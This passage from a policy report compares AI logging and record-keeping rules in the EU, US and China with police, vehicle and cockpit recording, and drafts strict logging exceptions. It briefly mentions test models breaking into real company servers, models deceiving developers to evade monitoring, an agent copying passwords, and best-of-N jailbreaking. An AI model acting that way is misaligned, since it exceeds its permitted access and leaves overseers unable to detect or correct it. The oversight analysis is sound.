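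The Act doesn't mention sampling either. For remote biometric identification, the words "each use" seem to rule it out. For other systems, a provider could argue that the Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that recording the full text for one application in ten meets that standard. This argument is reasonable for bulky detail, such as the complete text of every answer, but much weaker for whole interactions, because the log has to help identify risky situations and a sample is likely to miss rare ones.

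Article 12 requires systems to be able to log, and Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept. A more basic gap is that none of them plainly requires logging to stay switched on. A court would probably not accept an empty log as compliance, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which can require logging. But if the instructions treat logging as optional, the bank could argue that it kept all the logs that existed.

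Nobody has to prove that the logs are complete. On request, the provider must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, which it can do by showing that the software writes an entry when it should. This test of the product doesn't show whether the bank's installation logged all 4,000 applications last spring or only 3,100, and the logging articles don't require anyone to count the entries.

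The phrase "under their control" may matter most. Read naturally, it excludes logs that someone else holds. The company that runs the underlying language model is neither provider nor deployer of the hiring system, so Articles 19 and 26 don't apply to it. Yet it may hold the only readable copy of the model's reasoning about an applicant. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers about information and technical access, which the software firm could use to bargain for logs. The firm may still not get them. Punzi and colleagues warn that firms in this position struggle to obtain the technical information they need to show compliance, even though they are legally responsible for the finished system.

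The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a useful new power to order a company within its remit to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. But an order can't recover deleted logs, and the company may delete its logs after six months, even though the AI Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends.

### Two unfinished standards

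Standards bodies are still working out the details. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content for AI logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so these standards could determine what most logs contain.

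Neither ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, nor its European edition was final in June 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, and it reached the final-draft stage that spring. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities and requirements plus an information model, for use alongside a risk management system. The free preview of the earlier draft contains only cover pages, so anyone who wants to read the requirements has to buy them. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives June 14, 2027 as the planned date for the European edition.

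More of the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is public. CEN released it for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the finished standard on May 30, 2027. If CEN meets that date, companies will then have about six months before the first legal deadline.

The draft improves on the Act in at least two ways. First, it defines an event as a change of state of any type, including an expected change that doesn't happen, so a manager's approval that never arrived would count as an event to log. Second, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace it. For a hiring system that turned out to discriminate, this could mean years.

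But the draft also requires the provider to determine how much traceability its own system needs. Some guidance limits that discretion by requiring the provider to work from the hazards it has identified and keep reassessing which events to log. The provider can still fail to foresee hazards, such as the internet access that Anthropic didn't know its test machines had.

The draft's opening examples of events also seem to come from an older kind of AI. They include temperature readings, processor load, bandwidth and the accuracy of predictions. The definition is broad enough to cover an agent opening a file or sending an email, but providers would have to work that out for themselves. The draft also adopts a definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a certificate of log integrity might imply more than the usual signature checks can establish.

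### The carve-outs that matter for safety

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. It therefore imposes no logging duty on some of the most dangerous uses of AI. If a system also has civilian customers, the Act still covers their use of it.

The Act excludes systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)), and research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service (Article 2(8)). These exclusions matter a great deal for frontier models, because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase probably does not cover a model attacking a real company's servers, although one could argue that it does. The Act's rules on real-world testing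 are designed for trials with a written plan, a population and a duration, and Anthropic believed that it was testing in isolation.

People who use an AI system for purely private purposes have none of a deployer's duties, so they don't have to keep logs. Personal use is less of a worry because the provider's duties still apply, and a company that runs the system on its own servers will usually control most of the logs.

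Article 6(3) lets a provider take its own product out of the high-risk class. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks for deviations from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for a human assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. In the hiring example, a tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for the exemption, while one that scores applicants almost certainly wouldn't.

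The provider itself judges whether its system is high-risk. If it decides the system isn't, it must document its reasons, register the system and show the documentation to any authority that asks. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but cut two items from the register entry, including the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. Outsiders can still see that a company claimed this exemption, but will find it harder to tell from the register whether the claim was justified. A company that judged wrongly may not have kept the logs that would show its mistake.

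### Internal use at a frontier developer

Whether the Act applies when a company uses its own model internally is still unsettled. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments. The best argument for including internal use is probably the Act's definition of "putting into service", which covers supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, and companies elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. However, a developer could invoke the two research exclusions for models it uses to build other models.

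Winning this argument would change little for logging, though, because the logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists uses like recruitment and migration control, not AI research. A frontier developer could have to keep logs if its model screened job applicants in Dublin. The logging articles would probably not apply if the same model rewrote the company's training code, even though that use worries safety researchers far more.

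Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Most use a voluntary code to comply, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter partly covers internal use, since a signatory's risk framework must take into account the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells.

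The chapter also contains a good argument for logging in advance. According to one recital, information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it before learning of the incident. The signatories accept that they need processes to document relevant information beforehand, which would be very hard without logs. But the recital doesn't mention transcripts, a retention period or a share of interactions to be logged, and recitals explain commitments without adding new ones.

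*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter for the extra documentation on high-capability models. The Act's underlying list covers evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing and system architecture. These test records describe what the developer tried and found. A developer can produce an accurate test report from transcripts and then delete the transcripts.

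EU law therefore doesn't seem to expressly require frontier developers to log interactions from internal research use. The code makes it prudent to keep some record, and an AI Office inspector could reasonably ask what a signatory had kept, but neither gives outsiders a rule they could check compliance against.

### The United States: policies, reports and few logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. As Pistillo notes, it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk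 of death or serious injury.

None of these provisions requires developers to log interactions. The statute does require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule only covers documents the company wrote about its models. A developer must report incidents it discovers but doesn't have to keep the records that might reveal them, so the company with the thinnest logs could have the least to report. The definition of an incident also excludes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

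The first version of New York's RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, came closer to requiring records. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's and seem to have removed the requirement to record tests. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

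There are good reasons to require companies to publish policies and report incidents. Legislators can require a published policy without deciding what an AI log should look like, and a company can comply without storing more of its customers' conversations. Incident reports reach the state faster than an audit would. But both the policies and the reports depend on what the company chose to record, and these laws leave that choice almost entirely to the company.

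### Are AI chats financial records?

Older record-keeping rules may matter more to financial firms than new AI laws do. Under the EU AI Act, financial institutions keep the logs of their high-risk systems as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep the communications it sends and receives "relating to its business as such" for at least three years. Lawyers and compliance staff disagree about whether an employee's chat with an AI tool is such a communication.

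The main argument against requiring brokers to archive prompts is that a prompt has no human recipient. It resembles a search query or rough notes, which brokers don't normally have to archive. Keeping every prompt would also be expensive and might discourage staff from using the tools openly. The main argument for requiring it is that the rule depends on content. If an analyst asks a chatbot which bond suits a client and passes the answer on, the chat may be the only record of where the advice came from. A prompt to a hosted model also leaves the firm, and another company's computer replies.

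An email that an AI agent sends to a client is a communication, just as if an employee had typed it, but the steps that led to it are harder to classify. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, says its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version they used, though this is advice on good practice and not a new rule.

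The most sensible reading seems to be that chats are records when they bear on clients, orders or advice. Records kept on that basis would still be a poor basis for a safety review. If an agent copied passwords while tidying a shared drive, a reviewer would need to see it, but it might not be recorded because it doesn't look like securities business.

### China's six-month logs

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. "Network operators" is broad enough to include companies that offer AI services online. The logs must cover network operation and security events, so a company could probably comply without keeping any full conversations. The period matches the EU's minimum, but the Chinese requirement already applies and doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk.

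China's labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, normally require a visible label on content that could mislead people. Article 9 lets a provider omit the label if a user asks, but the user agreement must make the user's own labelling responsibilities clear, and the provider must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

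The log partly makes up for the missing label. If an unlabelled fake video causes harm, investigators can ask the provider which users requested unlabelled content that week. They may still struggle to match a name to the video, because the article expressly mentions the recipient but not the content. It is still a rare example of a law that grants an exception and requires a record of its use.

### The rules side by side

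| Rule | Who must record | What | How long | Main exceptions | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | System must be able to log relevant events; provider keeps logs under its control | At least six months | Military use; research and pre-market testing; Article 6(3); older systems without significant design changes | No. December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
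| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Logs under their control | At least six months | As above, plus personal use | No. Same dates |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most capable models | Risk framework, test documentation, incident information | Varies by document | Companies that don't sign | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Providers that choose to follow it | Events linked to hazards, monitoring and modifications | Longer where harm is irreversible | Provider sets the level of traceability | No. Draft |
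| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published framework and model reports; incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Five years for unredacted originals | No duty to log interactions | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Published framework; incident reports | Mainly reporting deadlines | No general duty to log interactions | No. January 1, 2027 |
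| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Business communications; internal AI chats disputed | At least three years | Material unrelated to the business | Yes |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network operation and security logs | At least six months | Full conversations not expressly included | Yes |
| China, labelling measures, Article 9 | Providers that supply unlabelled content on request | Logs, including who received it | At least six months | Applies only where the visible label is left off | Yes, since September 2025 |

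## How are exceptions to a recording duty written?

An exception is a stated class of interactions that the operator may leave out of the log or record only in part. Every workable recording duty needs exceptions, since logging software breaks down and some users have a legal right to refuse. Their wording largely determines whether a reviewer who finds a gap in the log can tell what caused it. Most AI rules are vague about exceptions, so the best examples come from the more detailed rules for police interviews, automated driving and aircraft cockpits.

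### Six triggers for an exception

Exceptions differ mainly in their trigger, the fact that releases the operator from recording.

| Trigger | Example | Who decides, and when | How easy it is to create on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A lawyer's advice or a patient's notes appear in the prompt | An employee or a filter, once the interaction has started | Easy: paste a privileged document into the prompt |
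| Person | A user objects to recording | The user, usually beforehand | Hard for a company to fake at scale, but a default setting can encourage it; easy if the user is an employee |
| System | A tool counts as low-risk | The provider, before release | Moderately easy: describe the tool narrowly or split it into parts |
| Setting | A run counts as research or testing | The team running it, beforehand | Very easy: change the label |
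| Technical failure | The log server is down | Nobody; staff find out during or after the failure | Very easy: let a disk fill up |
| Emergency | Engineers turn off logging to restore a hospital's service | Whoever is on duty, during the event | Fairly easy, because others hesitate to second-guess the decision |

An exception is most open to abuse when the party under review controls its trigger and can set it off at short notice, as with exceptions for research and technical failures. A team can call almost any run research, and Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during what the company considered tests. An exception for technical failures can apply without the team having to label the run at all.

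A provider classifies a system as low-risk before anyone knows what a particular interaction will contain, so the classification is a poor way to hide one embarrassing run. But a single wrong classification can keep every interaction with the system out of the log, possibly for years.

Someone has to look at the material to decide whether a content exception applies, and by then part of the interaction has already happened. An agent can also trigger the exception by accident. If it opens a folder of forty files and one is a letter from the company's lawyers, a broad exception would remove the whole run from the log. A narrower one would redact the letter and keep the other thirty-nine files and everything the agent did.

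### Police interviews: a closed list with reasons

In England and Wales, the Home Office's *Revised Code of Practice on audio recording interviews with suspects* (2018), known as Code E, requires police to record the whole of an interview with a suspect if a working device and a suitable room are available. They may make a written record instead "only if" one of these situations arises:

- no working device or suitable room is available, and the responsible officer reasonably believes that the interview shouldn't wait for one;
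- the suspect objects to recording, and the officer decides to accept the objection;
- a detainee refuses to go into or stay in the interview room, and officers can't safely use a device in the cell.

The police must still make a written record under any of these exceptions. A broken recorder alone doesn't justify an exception. According to the code's guidance, it is normally reasonable to delay a voluntary interview until it can be recorded, unless the delay could harm the case, for example by giving the suspect time to influence witnesses. Requiring both a broken recorder and a good reason not to wait makes an exception much harder to create on purpose, because an officer who unplugged the recorder would still have to explain why the interview couldn't happen the next day.

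Who decides depends on the situation. For a suspect in detention, the custody officer decides, who is responsible for detainees and normally isn't investigating the case. For a voluntary interview at a police station about a more serious offence, a sergeant or someone more senior decides. For minor offences, and for urgent interviews before an arrested suspect reaches the station, the interviewer can decide. Letting the interviewer decide is a weakness, though probably a tolerable one for minor offences.

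The responsible officer must note the reasons for not recording and the date and time of the decision, and make sure the suspect knows. The interviewer's written record must then state who made the decision, when, and where the reasons are. If one document goes missing, the other should show that it existed. According to the guidance, the decision may come up in court and the officer should be prepared to justify it.

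Code E has a good procedure for objections. The recorder is running when the suspect objects, and the interviewer explains that the objection has to go on the recording. The officer decides whether to switch the recorder off only after that, and may leave it on. Anyone who listens later can usually hear whether the suspect raised the objection or an officer suggested it. The interviewer also has to record the time of any break and the reason for it. After a short equipment failure, the interviewer explains what happened once recording resumes.

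Earlier versions were looser. The Home Office's *Code E Audio recording interviews with suspects* allowed the custody officer to authorise an unrecorded interview when recording was "not reasonably practicable". The Home Office's *Code F Visual recording with sound of interviews with suspects* (2010) had a similar clause and another for cases where it was clear from the outset that no prosecution would follow. The second clause relied on people predicting an outcome they could influence. The 2018 list for audio doesn't include it.

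A closed list can also grow. The Home Office (2015) explains that from 2013 any sergeant could authorise leaving a voluntary interview unrecorded. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2016) describes a further change under which police no longer had to record some interviews about four low-level offences: possessing cannabis, possessing khat, retail theft and criminal damage. The 2018 code still has an annex for four offence types, and so does the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *PACE Code E* (2026). But the Home Secretary has to consult before revising the English code, so changes to the list are public, whereas a company can usually change its own logging policy without telling anyone.

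Code E doesn't cover certain terrorism interviews, but a separate code requires police to record those on video with sound. Police therefore record more in this more sensitive setting, whereas the EU AI Act simply excludes military systems.

### Automated driving: a fixed list of events

UN Regulation No. 157, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver remains available to take over. Every car with such a system must have a data recorder that logs sixteen kinds of event, including switching the system on or off, a demand that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision and a severe failure of the system. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer can invoke an exception to recording.

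An entry contains the event, the reason for it where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. Entries this small take up little storage and reveal little about the driver, but investigators can't learn much from them about why the car acted as it did.

For a few routine events, such as the start and end of a lane change, the regulation generally requires the recorder to keep the data only if something serious, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, follows within 30 seconds. If a car changed lanes 200 times without trouble and collided on the 201st attempt, the recorder might hold only the 201st. An investigator could use that record to reconstruct the crash, but not to calculate how often lane changes go wrong.

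This is selective logging, because what the recorder keeps depends on what happened. It does little harm here, since it favours bad events and a machine applies a rule that regulators set in advance. A company that kept full AI transcripts only when a filter flagged something would be logging in much the same way, and would have the same trouble estimating how common a problem was.

The regulation sets no binding minimum for storage. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, and the manufacturer has to document the capacity. According to a footnote, a UN working party was considering 2,500 entries, or about six months of use at roughly 14 a day. A capacity limit like this is safer in a car than in software, because a driver would have to switch the system on and off about 1,250 times to push out an old entry, while an AI agent could produce 2,500 log entries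 in seconds. The regulation requires protection against erasing data, but ordinary overwriting wouldn't count as tampering. For AI logs, a minimum period is therefore safer than a minimum number of entries.

The recorder must also be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, and the car can't activate automated lane keeping without a working recorder. This makes a technical-failure exception almost unnecessary. An AI company could apply the same rule to risky agent runs, but it would be hard to justify for a service that a hospital depends on.

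Recording in vehicles is set to become more detailed. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and S&P Global reports that the rules require data recorders. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposed amendment to the draft that would have required camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after.

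### Recording everything and restricting its use

Cockpit voice recorders have almost no exceptions. They pick up the pilots' conversations and engine noise, and a pilot has no right to turn one off for a private remark. Overwriting old audio and limiting how recordings are used protect the crew's privacy. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from releasing the audio to the public, although it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, can't use a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

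The length of a cockpit voice recorder's loop determines how much audio survives. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) lengthened the loop to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) gives the previous requirement as two hours. With a two-hour loop, audio of a problem early in a ten-hour flight was recorded over before the plane landed. A 25-hour loop preserves it. AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* puts the extra cost at up to about $5,209 per aircraft.

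Even a 25-hour recording loop would be far too short for AI systems. A short loop suits aviation because people usually notice a crash or a near miss the same day. An AI incident can go unnoticed for months, as with Anthropic's January break-in, which came to light in August.

Restricting access to recordings can achieve much of what people expect from exceptions, and the other two regimes also restrict it. Under Code E, the interviewer seals a master recording at the end of the interview. If a court needs the recording, the police can't break the seal themselves, but must arrange for it to be broken in front of a representative of the Crown Prosecution Service. In some other cases an independent person attends. Regulation No. 157 allows national law to require that when investigators retrieve data about a crash, the system replaces the date and time with the number of seconds before the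 event, although the car still stores the full entry.

An AI company could seal sensitive transcripts in a similar way. It would encrypt each transcript as it recorded it and give the key to someone outside the product team, who would release a transcript only for a stated investigation and log each release. The advantage over an exception is that the company can unseal a transcript it sealed unnecessarily.

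Thieves can still steal a sealed record, a court can order its release, and new management can change who may read it. Pilots have some legal protection, which is stronger than a promise in a company's privacy policy. When a patient describes an illness to a chatbot, keeping no record may be safest. Sealing seems much better than keeping no record for a company's own research secrets and legal advice, where the company controls the store and the main worry is that too many people will read the records.

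### A loose clause and a strict one

Some exceptions will remain even with sealed storage, and a company could write them very differently. A loose clause might read:

*The operator records every interaction unless recording is impracticable.*

A strict version takes more space:

1. The operator records every interaction unless (a) the user objected before it began, (b) the logging service and its backup had both failed, or (c) keeping the logging on would have put someone in immediate danger.
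2. The login system registers objections. Monitoring software registers the start and end of a failure. The duty safety officer, who doesn't report to the product team, decides on emergencies before anyone turns off logging.
3. Within an hour, the operator writes an exception entry for each unrecorded interaction. The entry contains a serial number, the start and end times, the model version, an account code, the exception relied on, and the person or component that invoked it.
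4. If the operator can't show that an exception applied, the interaction counts as in scope and unlogged.
5. If failures and emergencies together exceed 1% of a month's interactions, the operator explains why to the reviewer within 14 days.
6. An emergency authorisation lasts four hours. The list in point 1 lapses after two years unless the operator and the reviewer renew it.

The closed list in point 1 stops an operator from inventing a reason after the fact. An exception for when recording is "impracticable" could cover a broken server, a high storage bill or a manager's dislike of paperwork, and a reviewer would have to argue about what the word meant before looking at any case.

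The timing of an exception matters because people who already know how a run ended can choose to omit the records of bad ones. A user can object, or an emergency authorisation can be given, before the outcome is known, but a technical failure can't be declared in advance, so the clause relies on monitoring software to set its start and end. Otherwise an engineer could claim that a ten-minute failure lasted long enough to cover an awkward run an hour later.

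The safety officer sits outside the product team for the same reason that the custody officer is normally separate from the investigation. Someone with a release date to meet has an interest in turning off slow or embarrassing logging. Naming the officer also gives the reviewer someone to question. Independence takes time, however, so a firm with five employees may have to pay an outsider or accept a weaker check.

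Point 4 puts the burden of proof on the operator, which usually holds the evidence. Code E comes close to this with its instruction that officers be ready to justify themselves. Without such a rule, an operator would benefit from poor documentation, because it would leave the reviewer unable to disprove the operator's claims.

A ceiling on exceptions catches abuse that looks harmless case by case. Each of fifty failures might have a believable explanation, even though the total is ten times what a competent firm would expect. The clause sets no ceiling on user objections, because a company can't reject an objection for exceeding a monthly limit. A company that exceeds the ceiling must explain why but isn't automatically penalized, since an honest company might have one severe outage.

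The expiry dates deal with exceptions that are no longer needed. When the four-hour limit runs out, someone has to turn logging back on or ask again, and at the two-year review the operator has to show that it still needs each item on the list.

### What an auditor can test

Suppose the company handles one million interactions in a month, logs 970,000 of them and invokes exceptions for the other 30,000, or 3%. Under the loose clause, the auditor gets 970,000 transcripts and may not realise that any are missing. If the billing system shows a total of one million, the auditor knows the size of the gap but not its cause. The company can reply that recording was impracticable, and there is little more to test. Very different events leave the same trace:

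| What happened | Under the loose clause | Under the strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| A user objected | No record | An entry that should match the user's settings |
| The log server failed | No record | Entries that should match the monitoring alerts |
| An engineer hid a run | No record | A false entry that other evidence may contradict, or no entry and a total that doesn't add up |

Under the strict clause, the company also has to produce 30,000 exception entries. Suppose 21,000 are for objections, 8,400 for failures and 600 for emergencies. The auditor can start by counting the entries. If there were only 29,400, the other 600 interactions would have neither a transcript nor an entry, and the company would have broken the rule whatever its explanation.

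Next, the auditor can draw 300 entries at random and compare them with account settings, monitoring alerts and the safety officer's notes. If 12 of them (4%) have no support, the auditor can estimate that about 1,200 of the month's exceptions are unsupported, and the true number is probably between about 600 and 2,100. If all 300 have support, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 300 of the month's entries (1%) lack it.

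Random sampling is much worse at finding a few deliberate omissions. If an engineer used the emergency exception to hide 30 runs, a sample of 300 from all 30,000 entries would have about a 26% chance of including any of them. But each entry names the exception relied on, so the auditor can sample emergencies separately. A sample of 300 from the 600 emergency entries would include about 15 of the hidden runs on average. The auditor would still have to recognise those entries as false without a transcript, so evidence from other systems is very important.

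Comparing records across teams can help show whether a reported logging failure was real, because a real failure of the logging service should affect everyone who was using it. If forty teams have normal transcripts from 2:10 to 2:25 in the afternoon and one team has only "failure" entries, that team should have to explain them.

These tests depend on the billing total, because a company that controlled the only count of interactions could delete both a transcript and its exception entry and still make all its numbers agree.

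### The case against strict exceptions

Strict exceptions can create a lot of paperwork. Writing the 30,000 entries by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of six or seven full-time staff. But software can write the entries for objections and failures at almost no cost. If the safety officer spent ten minutes on each of the 600 emergency entries, they would take 100 hours, or less if one decision covered a whole incident. A frontier developer could afford this, but it would burden a small firm, which could reasonably have simpler rules for low-stakes uses.

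Rigidity is harder to fix, because nobody can list every good reason in advance. Staff whose legitimate reason isn't on the list will be tempted to choose the closest item, which produces tidy entries with false reasons. A very strict rule could also push people towards tools that the company doesn't log. One compromise is an "other" category that needs senior approval, has a very low ceiling and expires within days. This brings back some of the looseness of "impracticable", but reviewers can count and examine its uses.

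Exception entries can also reveal what the exception was meant to protect. For example, an entry might show that the finance director's account invoked legal privilege at 11 p.m., two days before a merger, or include a patient's account name at a psychiatric clinic. Code E addresses a similar problem by allowing officers who could be in danger if a suspect learned their names to give a warrant number and their police station instead. It requires a note of the reason.

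Companies can use codes in the same way, but vaguer entries are harder to check. An entry with only a month and no account can't be matched to a fifteen-minute outage or a user's objection. Companies would do better to seal the detailed entries and give most readers a version with rounded times and coded accounts. The auditor could then ask for the full details of the 300 entries in the sample, leaving the other 29,700 sealed.

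## What do privacy and customer confidentiality keep out of the record?

The most defensible exceptions to mandatory recording protect someone other than the company under review. A patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot has good reason to want no copy kept, as does a bank that sends client files to a hosted model. European privacy law partly supports the patient, and the large AI providers offer the bank contracts to store almost nothing. Without those records, safety reviewers cannot examine either exchange.

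### What European privacy law asks of a log

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost any log of what identifiable people typed. Two of its principles conflict with broad logging. Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and storage limitation stops it from keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A possible future investigation is a weak purpose under both principles, although Anthropic's old transcripts turned out to be useful in roughly that way.

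The GDPR also gives companies reasons to keep logs. A company must be able to show that it handles data lawfully. A job applicant who suspects that a bank's hiring software discriminated against her may need the log more than anyone. The right to erasure does not apply where a law requires the company to keep the data, so if the applicant asked for deletion after two months, the bank could probably keep the entries that the AI Act requires it to keep for six months.

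The AI Act mostly doesn't specify which entries a log must contain, and it makes its retention period subject to data protection law. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the Act requires only a minimal log, and that keeping the full text of each CV and answer needs some other justification. The usual one is the company's legitimate interest, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the log. For health data and other sensitive categories, the company also needs one of the GDPR's narrower grounds. A company that logs systems outside the high-risk class, as safety reviewers would like, can't rely on the Act's logging articles. A vague recording duty therefore tends to produce minimal logs, and a rule that named the fields to record and the retention period would help privacy lawyers as much as reviewers.

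As of June 2026, companies were still waiting for joint EU guidance on how to reconcile the GDPR with the AI Act. In January, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the plan to simplify the AI Act. They supported the plan but said simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB, *114th Plenary meeting*, 2026). They also announced that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In March, Bertuzzi's *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (2026) reported that a draft would come within months. In June, *A view from Brussels*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still described the draft as forthcoming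 and expected a final version by the end of the year at best.

### How long providers keep conversations

For most AI services, the provider sets its own policy on how long it keeps conversations. OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the retention periods for programmers and businesses that use the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers its consumer plans. The ChatGPT periods below are the ones OpenAI published in 2025.

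| Service | Normal period | What the provider may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Content it needs to meet a legal duty or prevent harm; some features store content until the customer deletes it |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Content it needs for legal or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion | Content it needs to meet a legal duty |
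| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content for up to 2 years; classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | As for the API; also up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |

Anthropic's retention periods depend heavily on whether an automatic filter flagged the conversation. Suppose API customers have a million conversations in January, of which 100 are seriously harmful, and the filter catches 80 of those along with 5,000 innocent ones. By late March the provider may have only the 5,080 flagged conversations. The 20 harmful ones the filter missed would be gone, and a reviewer could not find out how many there had been. Even if the provider had kept a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, it would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20.

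### What "zero" retention leaves behind

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Only some businesses can get one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both require prior approval. The contracts mainly cover the API and products that run on it. Consumer ChatGPT plans have never qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

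Anthropic and OpenAI still keep some data from customers who have zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it keeps files uploaded through its file-storage feature until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and for the reports that US law requires. Zero retention doesn't cover account, usage and billing data, because they aren't customer content. Some OpenAI features, including one for running agents and one for saving conversations, can also store content for these customers.

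An investigator might learn from the remaining records that an account sent 40,000 requests in March and that a classifier flagged twelve of them, but couldn't read any of the twelve. The customer may have its own copy, in which case the contract has only moved the record. That is reasonable for a hospital with a good archive, but an ordinary zero retention contract doesn't seem to require the customer to keep anything.

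### Refusing zero retention for the strongest models

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the 5.2 versions added on November 9. Prompts and answers stay in storage for at least 30 days, even if the customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved staff read the stored text, normally after an automatic flag, and records each access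 in a tamper-proof log.

Many regulated firms found the rule hard to accept, and Anthropic has since softened it. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until a replacement scheme is ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, under which a customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that data and send any flags to the customer without an Anthropic employee having to look at them.

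OpenAI instead kept zero retention and added a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing, which it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Automated software compares related interactions in storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff don't normally read. Where severe risks make this necessary, it can instead keep flagged content and let staff read it. The two companies' policies are therefore more similar than their announcements made them sound.

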